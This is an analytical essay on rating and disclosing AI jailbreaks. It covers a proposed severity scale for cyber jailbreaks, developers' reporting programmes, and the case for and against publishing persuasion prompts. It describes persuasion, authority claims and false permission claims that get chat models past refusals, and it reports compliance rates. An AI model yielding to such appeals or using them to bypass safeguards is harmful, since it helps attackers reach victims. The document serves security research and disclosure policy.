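Anthropic considered the Amazon bypass minor and the government thought it justified export controls, but neither could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Software security has had such a measure for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates flaws from 0 to 10, which gives companies and officials a common starting point even when they disagree. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June 2026, it said it was drafting a similar scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. Within days it published a fuller draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

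### Levels, axes and sums

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
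| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

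A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if its output would help an expert hacker than if it would help only a novice. Ease of weaponization depends instead on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes days of clever prompting scores low on ease of weaponization, but it can still score high on capability gain if it produces something an expert would want. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few results that work.

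The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

To get the level, the rater adds up the four scores and looks up the total in a table. But if the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the rater may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

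Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, as the exponential levels suggest, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the factors together. However, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should score zero regardless of the other factors. A sum cannot ensure this, so the scale needs the separate stopping rule.

The floor limits the rater's discretion, but a rating can still change. It can fall when someone re-rates the same jailbreak against newer tools, as the Log4Shell example shows, or rise if the method becomes public.

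### One method, before and after publication

The June outline gave a low discoverability score to techniques that require specialist knowledge and a high score to those already available online. The July draft added that a technique can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an intermediate level for techniques that a tester could find with standard effort.

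Suppose a researcher spends months developing a persuasive appeal that gets a well-guarded model to search software for security flaws. The appeal takes only one message and works on many kinds of software. The researcher reports it privately and later publishes it, and the developer changes nothing in between. In one version, weaker public models find the same flaws on request, while in the other, only a few top human experts could find them.

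| Axis | Weaker models give the same help: private | Published | Weaker models do not: private | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | 4 (the maximum) | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Not scored | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Not scored | High | High |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Not scored | 0 | Full marks |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-0 | Sum of the first three | The same sum plus full marks for discoverability |

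Publication can affect the rating only if weaker models do not give the same help. In that case, it adds the full discoverability score, even though the method and the model are unchanged. This raises the jailbreak a level if the earlier total was close enough to the next boundary. The published version would resemble one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4, which Mitchell describes as a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

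A jailbreak gets a higher rating if it is public than if it is reported privately. This is reasonable as a measure of present danger, since more people can use a published method, but it could create a bad incentive. Anthropic plans to use the scale to calibrate its responses and has promised to start work immediately on the most severe class of jailbreaks, so a privately reported method may get less attention. A finder who has waited months for an answer could then make a fix more urgent by publishing the method. A developer could avoid this by rating each method twice, once as a secret and once as if it had leaked, and using the second rating to set the deadline for a fix.

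Scoring confidentiality as zero also assumes that nobody else has found the method. That is plausible for an elaborate technical attack that took months to build, but much less so for something a stranger might type by accident.

The draft does not resolve how to score a method that is both easy to find and confidential. One rule gives it full marks because it "might as well be public", and another gives it zero because a trusted reporter has kept it quiet. Many persuasive prompts would meet both conditions. The answer may depend on what counts as the technique. If the technique is claiming authority, it has long been public, and publishing another example adds nothing to the score. If it is one carefully tested prompt that works on a particular model, keeping it private could still make a difference.

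### How well it fits persuasion

CJS covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to the drug requests in the Wharton study or the plan for discouraging voters that Transformer got from Claude. Anthropic also excludes fraud and scams, including manipulation of people that involves no malware, from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of these activities.

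The same four axes could probably work for other subjects, but capability gain would be harder to score. In cybersecurity, a tester can give a weaker model the same code and see whether it finds the same flaw. Laboratory work has no equally quick test. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and still left the answer uncertain.

Within cybersecurity, most persuasion methods would score high on ease of weaponization, because they need little skill with language models, and often on discoverability too. Trivial and serious methods would then differ almost entirely in capability gain and breadth, which persuasion experiments, including Wharton's, usually don't measure.

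Compliance rates affect the score for ease, since a method that needs fewer retries scores higher. But a large experimental effect may hardly change that score. Suppose a model complies with a request 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% with it, as in the pooled Wharton results. Someone who kept starting new conversations would need about 2.8 attempts on average without persuasion and 1.9 with it. This is a clear psychological effect, but it would save an attacker only about one attempt. By contrast, in the 2025 result in which GPT-4o mini's compliance rose from 0.7% to 100%, the average would fall from about 140 attempts to one.

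A claim of permission, like those in the Cisco Talos logs, is harder to rate because the help would be legitimate if the claim were true. Fable 5 is a less ambiguous case, because Anthropic expects to block penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and similar work for everyone until it can better limit access to users it knows to be legitimate. A false claim that unlocked such work on Fable 5 would therefore bypass a deliberate rule.

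The scale does not measure what a finding teaches. A prompt that reveals why a whole family of models complies when flattered gets the same rating as an unexplained trick with the same effects. None of the four axes corresponds to Rando's test for whether a jailbreak paper is worth publishing. A severity scale does not need to measure this, but anyone who used the rating alone to decide on publication would consider the potential harm without the benefits.

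### Who does the rating

The companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used on, or sell access to them. Anthropic's interest is especially clear because the finding in the Amazon report led to its model being taken off the market. The company found in tests that weaker models could produce everything in that report, so under the stopping rule in the standard it has proposed, the bypass would probably rate CJS-0 and hardly count.

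It is still sensible for the standard to compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, and security experts outside Anthropic made the same comparison in June. However, the rating depends heavily on the first score, capability gain. The floor rule stops a developer from lowering a level after calculating it, but a developer that scores capability gain as zero never has to calculate anything else.

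The choice of baseline also means that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of better-guarded models become less serious, since attackers have an alternative. The subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest ...", describes the same situation from the public's point of view. CJS would correctly rate those jailbreaks as adding little, but every developer could then use the others' weak safeguards to justify leaving its own flaws alone. FAR.AI's ranking avoids this by rating each model on what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, regardless of what other models allow.

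Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want it extended to other catastrophic risks, but they object to companies grading their own jailbreaks. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what the testers found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting whoever finds a jailbreak appeal its rating to an independent expert. Senior leaders at the company would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often it did so. They also want scoring rules detailed enough for a specialist to predict a submission's rating. A good test of CJS would be to give the same ten jailbreaks to the developer, a government tester and an outside researcher, and see how often they assign the same level.

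Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (July 2026), an essay in a security newsletter, recounts how organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or can reach it. The essay cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based rules with a method that accounts for more of the circumstances.

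CJS has a similar gap, because none of its axes measures whether attackers are using the jailbreak. In June, Anthropic's own example of the most severe class was a jailbreak in active use that was devastating power grids or banks. A rater could account for active use under the floor rule, but only at their own discretion.

Resilient Cyber also says ratings should reflect what the jailbroken model can reach, since a customer service chatbot is less dangerous than an agent that controls a company's live systems. That access matters a lot when an outsider hijacks somebody else's agent, but less in the cases CJS mainly addresses, where the user is the attacker and takes the model's output elsewhere.

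The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body to own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8, covers a wider range of problems, including data poisoning and misaligned agents. The author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Moving the scale there would not remove the companies' influence, because the founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But they also include people from government agencies and universities, so no single developer could easily set the terms.

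The essay's worst case was a collection of incompatible scales, and several scales already exist. Besides CJS and OWASP's system, the security group 0DIN has its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which scores jailbreak tactics across models, topics and scenarios. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Those criteria closely resemble the first three axes of CJS, and a scale with only those three would give a method the same rating before and after publication.

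The Forum's involvement could make a common standard more likely, since OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named in June. But both scales are proposals, and neither requires companies to fix anything or governments to hold back.

### Where a finder can send a report

Anthropic launched a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 alongside the scale. It runs on HackerOne, and the company said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The programme does not pay finders or require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders are explicitly free to tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

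Reporting channels elsewhere are more restrictive or barely exist, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | No NDA, and publication after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, biological, chemical and similar weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | NDA, and no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
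| OpenAI, biological, chemical and similar weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok | An email address, outside the bounty programme | No published commitment to act |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None |

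Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications on a rolling basis and invites successful applicants through HackerOne. They are bound by an NDA but may say publicly that the programme exists. An older round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, asked researchers to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet released. Secrecy is easier to defend in that case than for a flaw the company has already fixed, because the company could still change the classifiers before the public depended on them.

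These terms apparently deter some researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's biology bounty who was interested in the work but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. In the meantime, researchers could notify governments and other affected developers. Their proposal would suit persuasion fairly well, since a general description is often enough to tell other researchers which social cue worked.

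Google helped draft a scale for rating jailbreaks but offers people who find one no good way to report it. Its feedback button lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but not explain the method that produced it or find out whether anyone read the complaint. The method is the important part of a report on a persuasive prompt, because a prompt that works half the time may produce a harmless answer on the next try.

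Even at Anthropic, the terms depend on the subject of the request. Someone who found a persuasive appeal that got Fable 5 to write an exploit could submit it through the open programme and eventually publish it. If the same appeal produced instructions for a biological weapon, the finder would need an invitation and an NDA.

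## Whether the case for disclosing software flaws applies to persuasion

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security and relies on assumptions about flaws and fixes that usually hold for software. These assumptions are hard to apply to persuasion, because a program's flaw is normally in a specific part of the code, and nobody has found a specific part of a chat model that makes it possible to persuade.

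### Why publishing software flaws helps defenders

The security community has long held that reporting a software flaw helps defenders, who learn what to fix, more than it helps attackers. Anthropic repeats this argument in its post on the severity scale and adds that the US government has long agreed.

For example, suppose a program accepts more text than it has room for, and an attacker can use the overflow to take control of the computer. A programmer can find the line that fails to check the length, add the check, and rerun the attack to confirm that it no longer works. Once the company sends out an update, anyone who reads about the flaw learns a method that fails on every updated machine.

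Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that software patches often take only weeks and remove the flaw completely. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how security researchers have spent decades, often against pressure from industry, resisting the idea that hiding how a system works will protect it.

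Some flaws in other fields don't fit this pattern. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that no simple countermeasure would fully prevent this, short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Unlike software, which a company can update over the internet, locks have to be changed in person at every building.

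### Finding, fixing and checking

A model's tendency to give in to flattery comes from many parts of its training, including the human text it learned from and refusal training that covers some wordings better than others, rather than from a line of code. A developer who receives a persuasive prompt knows that the model fails on it, but usually not why.

Some of what makes chat models open to persuasion is also worth keeping. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The trick worked because people treat a familiar voice as evidence of identity, a habit too useful to abandon. It is similarly useful for a chat model to consider what users say about themselves.

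The developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt, or add the prompt to a classifier's examples, but the fix may not cover much else. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts from four platforms, found that paraphrasing defeated a safeguard developers had introduced against such prompts. In 2026, FAR.AI's reworded versions of public techniques also often worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, but blocking all "appeals to authority" would also block pharmacists who mention their job.

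Distributing a fix is easy by comparison, at least for a model that runs on the company's own servers, and much easier than it is for a lock.

Checking the fix takes more work than it does for most software. Persuasive prompts work only some of the time, so the developer has to estimate how often the model complies. If the model refuses the reported prompt 300 times in a row, the developer can be about 95% confident that the compliance rate is below 1%. That result covers only one wording, and a rate just under 1% would probably still let someone succeed within a few hundred tries.

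Cialdini's principles are in a popular book, so a general report that authority or commitment works on chat models helps neither attackers nor developers much. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of long conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general framings that succeeded and withholds the exact prompts. Its author notified none of the companies, reasoning that the weakness was already in the literature. That is a reasonable argument for not reporting the framings to them but a poor one for not sharing the prompts, because a company that knows about a weakness can still use a working example to test its repair.

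### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. Supporters of openness borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed something to study, and that secrecy doesn't work as a defense. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that each claim depends on facts that differ between fields.

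Shevlane and Dafoe consider what publication changes for attackers and defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have discovered it or heard it from one another. The attackers who benefit most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Defenders benefit if publication brings more people to work on the problem, and if an effective solution exists and can spread at a reasonable cost.

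Publishing a general finding about persuasion would help few attackers, because almost anyone who can flatter a chatbot could have thought of doing so. But a tested prompt takes no skill to paste, so it helps people who would otherwise have given up after the first refusal. It would probably also spread quickly, since *Do Anything Now* identified 131 communities that shared jailbreak prompts in 2023.

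Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more security harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life, which nobody can patch. But when people persuade a chat model to break its rules, they use ordinary social behaviour against a machine, which its owner can change. Their pessimism therefore carries over only partly. Persuasion is still hard to fix where it relies on useful habits that the developer wants the model to keep, but distributing a fix is much less of a problem.

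They also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good rule for persuasion research, where each new set of prompts adds only a little to the previous one and every team could otherwise use the same excuse.

Researchers can still legitimately consider what attackers already have when deciding what to publish. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, justifies publishing its measurements partly on the grounds that companies already sell services that support this manipulation. However, it withholds the templates for generating the content.

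A paper about attacks does not automatically help defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57% acknowledged the work was dual-use, but only 15% reported countermeasures, or 33% if generic advice counts. A persuasion paper that tests no defence similarly leaves the developer with most of the work of developing one.

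### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to an especially potent option, even if everything about it is already public.

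A set of working prompts is closest to a data hazard. The idea that persuasion works on chat models is too familiar to be much of an idea hazard. The Wharton results could also create an attention hazard, which is easier to overlook, because they suggest which of the seven principles to try first, namely commitment. But Bostrom was concerned about adversaries who face countless ways to do harm. A person with seven options can try them all in an afternoon, and the ranking may not hold for another model or wording.

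Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable. Icaro Lab's statement that its poems were too dangerous to share could have had this effect on some readers. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have historically often served special interests. That history may be relevant when a company asks someone who found a flaw in its product to stay silent about it permanently.

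His paper takes no side on policy, and says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. A later explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are information hazards*, argues against applying the label to a whole field, such as all biological research, without a specific reason to expect harm. On that view, one hazardous persuasion study is not enough reason to call another hazardous.

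Jeff Kaufman, who moved from software engineering to biosecurity, attributes the two fields' different disclosure customs to their circumstances. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (Kaufman, 2023) describes a software culture in which people who find a flaw keep the details quiet for perhaps 90 days, then publish them in depth so that others can learn to find similar flaws. In biology, there is no vendor to notify, a specific fix can take years, and protecting people in the meantime can be extremely expensive, so he thinks greater secrecy is right. A hosted chat model falls somewhere between the two, because its vendor can act within days but a fully general fix may not exist.

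Bruce Schneier draws nearly the opposite lesson from cryptography. *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, about two controversial papers on bird flu, argues that neither deleting technical details nor imposing export controls will work. He may well be right about determined specialists, who can often reconstruct a missing step, but someone who wants a prompt to paste into a chat window is less likely to try.

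### A test for each detail

A researcher doesn't have to publish everything or nothing, so it helps to consider each detail separately. A simple test is to publish a detail if

harm averted by better or earlier fixes > added attempts × success rate × harm per success.

"Added attempts" are the ones people make only because of the publication, and the success rate is the rate for those attempts.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that over the next year people will try 10,000 times to persuade the model to comply with some harmful request, whatever the researcher does, and that each success causes $1,000 of harm. The first column is for publishing a general finding, such as "this model gives in to appeals to authority". The second is for publicly releasing a ready-made set of prompts. The second column includes only the extra benefit of that release after the researcher has published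 the finding and sent the prompts privately to the developer.

| | General finding | Ready-made prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the success rate of the 10,000 attempts | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Successes averted | 100 | 50 |
| Harm averted | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Added attempts | 200 | 2,000 |
| Success rate of added attempts | 10% | 20% |
| Added successes | 20 | 400 |
| Harm added | $20,000 | $400,000 |
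| Result | Publish | Withhold |

Publishing the general finding averts five times as much harm as it adds, but an error of more than a factor of five in any one of the quantities could reverse that result. The estimate of added attempts is probably not that far off, because the idea is already so familiar. The benefit from fixes could easily be overestimated by that much, since a developer may ignore the report or block only one wording. The result therefore depends on whether publication leads to a better fix.

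Whether the test favours releasing the prompts depends on how many extra attempts they attract. If they attracted only 200, as the general finding did, they would add 40 successes and avert 50, and the test would narrowly favour release. Lowering their success rate to the general finding's 10% would not be enough, because 2,000 attempts would still produce 200 successes.

Waiting for a fix could change the second result by lowering the success rate. If the developer first blocked the prompts so well that they worked only 2% of the time, the 2,000 attempts would add 40 successes, and release would pass. This is how coordinated disclosure makes it reasonably safe to publish the details of a software flaw. But with these numbers the margin disappears at a success rate of 2.5%, and people who reworded the prompts might succeed much more often than that.

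Greater harm per success does not change whether publication does more harm than good, because it raises the harm of each success publication adds and the benefit of each one it prevents by the same amount. Severity does matter when publication attracts people with worse aims than those already trying, or when the possible harm is so great that an average is a poor guide. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of models' resistance to jailbreaks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) judged each release by its worst realistic harm instead of its expected harm, and treated every disclosure as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result.

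Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for persuasion, least of all the number of added attempts. The test is still useful for showing why two people disagree about releasing the prompts. They may agree about how dangerous the subject is but differ over how many people would copy the prompts. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's account, the test leaves out the scientific value of publishing, which could justify a small loss of security.

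### Rando's argument against most jailbreak papers

Javier Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, thinks that new jailbreak papers usually have little scientific value. He regards refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a way to evaluate it. Researchers learned from the first jailbreaks that refusals fail when someone manipulates the input. They later found fundamentally new methods, such as optimised text that also worked on models it was not designed for. Since then, he argues, most papers have only raised the success rate of a known method. He compares the field to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for higher scores. Researchers who test defences still use the original optimisation attack, not its slightly improved successors.

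*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) uses the history of the overflow flaw described earlier as a model for better research. It recounts that after the first well-known paper on exploiting the flaw, the important contributions were new kinds of exploitation and defences that made the old kinds harder. Security researchers did not write hundreds more papers about minor variations.

The criteria he sets out for ICLR Blogposts call for a paper to address a new kind of vulnerability or a defence that somebody claims is robust, and to use requests that the developer's policy actually forbids. A paper should not revive a patched attack with a small change, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He also encourages work on new kinds of systems, such as agents and models that accept images.

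Rando records two objections besides the defence of incremental papers. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work and tend to believe theirs is the paper worth writing. He agrees, and suggests consulting outsiders while planning a project. The other is that the field might be making real progress, since deployed systems are getting harder to break. Rando attributes most of that to closed products with many protective components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone is closer to solving the underlying problem. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are consistent with his view, because the improvement was mainly in the safeguards around the model.

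A persuasion paper would fail these criteria if it found a more effective kind of flattery that raised compliance from 51% to 56%. It would also fail if it added an eighth principle to Cialdini's seven and showed that the new principle sometimes works too.

The 2026 Wharton study is harder to classify. It probably fails as a demonstration of an attack, because Zeng and colleagues had already shown that persuasion works. It also used requests that the models sometimes answered anyway, which is almost the opposite of attacking a defence that somebody claims is robust. The study has a better case as a controlled test. Rando asks whether a project helps people understand how a model's security fails, and a comparison that changes only the social cue can help with that.

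An experiment that explained the effect, by removing a cue's social meaning or by looking inside the model, would meet the criteria for disclosure more easily. Developers could use the result to train against the cause instead of the wording. The prompts in such a study might be no better at defeating refusals than those in a paper that failed the criteria, so the criteria apply to the comparison a researcher uses the prompts to make.

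Passing Rando's test is a reason to do the research. The researcher must still decide whether readers need the prompts.

### The case for releasing everything

Replication is the best scientific reason to publish a persuasion experiment's exact prompts, since nobody can properly repeat the experiment without them. Full release also exposes mistakes that a summary would hide. Meincke and colleagues printed the controls from the 2025 Wharton study, so readers can see that some of them may have discouraged compliance.

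Outside checks already seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share could be as high as 28%, which would still be low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem in biology and chemistry, where legal limits and information hazards often lead researchers to test harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, leaving a gap in the evidence about how large the risks are.

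Full release also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding. A customer or regulator with the prompts can run them instead of relying on either side's description. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a reason not to acknowledge reports, because a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit. Public evidence would weaken that incentive. But customers can hold companies accountable in some ways without the prompts. For example, they can use FAR.AI's ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* without knowing how to carry out any of the attacks.

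Independent defenders may have the most practical need for the material. Researchers usually send private reports to a few large companies, so a small firm adapting an open model or an academic building a classifier receives nothing. Both could use real examples for training and testing. In the worked example, the main developer already has a private copy, so much of the benefit of releasing the prompts could come from the improvements these other defenders make.

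### The case for holding the prompts back

Restricting access to effective prompts protects mainly against people who would give up before writing one themselves. If there are enough of these people, restriction is useful even if it doesn't stop experts.

Automation makes a public set of prompts more dangerous than its success rate suggests. At a compliance rate of 2%, a user would need 50 attempts on average, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program. The program could also try every prompt with many harmful requests on many models, or give the prompts to another model as examples and ask for more. A developer may notice that much activity on its own service, but it cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computer.

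The argument that publication leads to a fix is also weaker for models that people can download, because a prompt that works on a copy already in use may keep working indefinitely. This matters more for a business that has built a public service on an old version and does not know that it needs replacing than for an attacker who can switch to an uncensored model, as one did in the Cisco Talos logs.

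Maple and colleagues faced this problem because all eight systems in their benchmark have downloadable weights. Known jailbreak techniques raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7% on average. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, which are generally the easiest to run privately, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

They published their general method, error rates and combined results, but withheld the attack prompts, templates and code. They ask whether a detail only documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. They also withheld the prompts because a company could train its model to pass a published test. A public set of persuasive prompts would lose its value as a test in the same way.

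The benchmark organisation, MLCommons, had cited "cybersecurity norms" as the reason for an earlier decision to withhold attack prompts. Those norms usually lead to publication after a delay, but MLCommons has set no date for releasing the prompts. In practice, its policy is closer to the biosecurity custom that Kaufman describes.

MLCommons allows outside checking by keeping the full evidence available to authorised auditors and researchers. So far one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attack code, so the review was not fully independent. The same arrangement could give a psychologist the exact wording of a persuasion experiment without publishing it. It would work only if someone other than the original researchers could approve access, because those researchers could otherwise refuse the people most likely to find a mistake. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for deciding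 disputes over hazardous information, which could help with such refusals.
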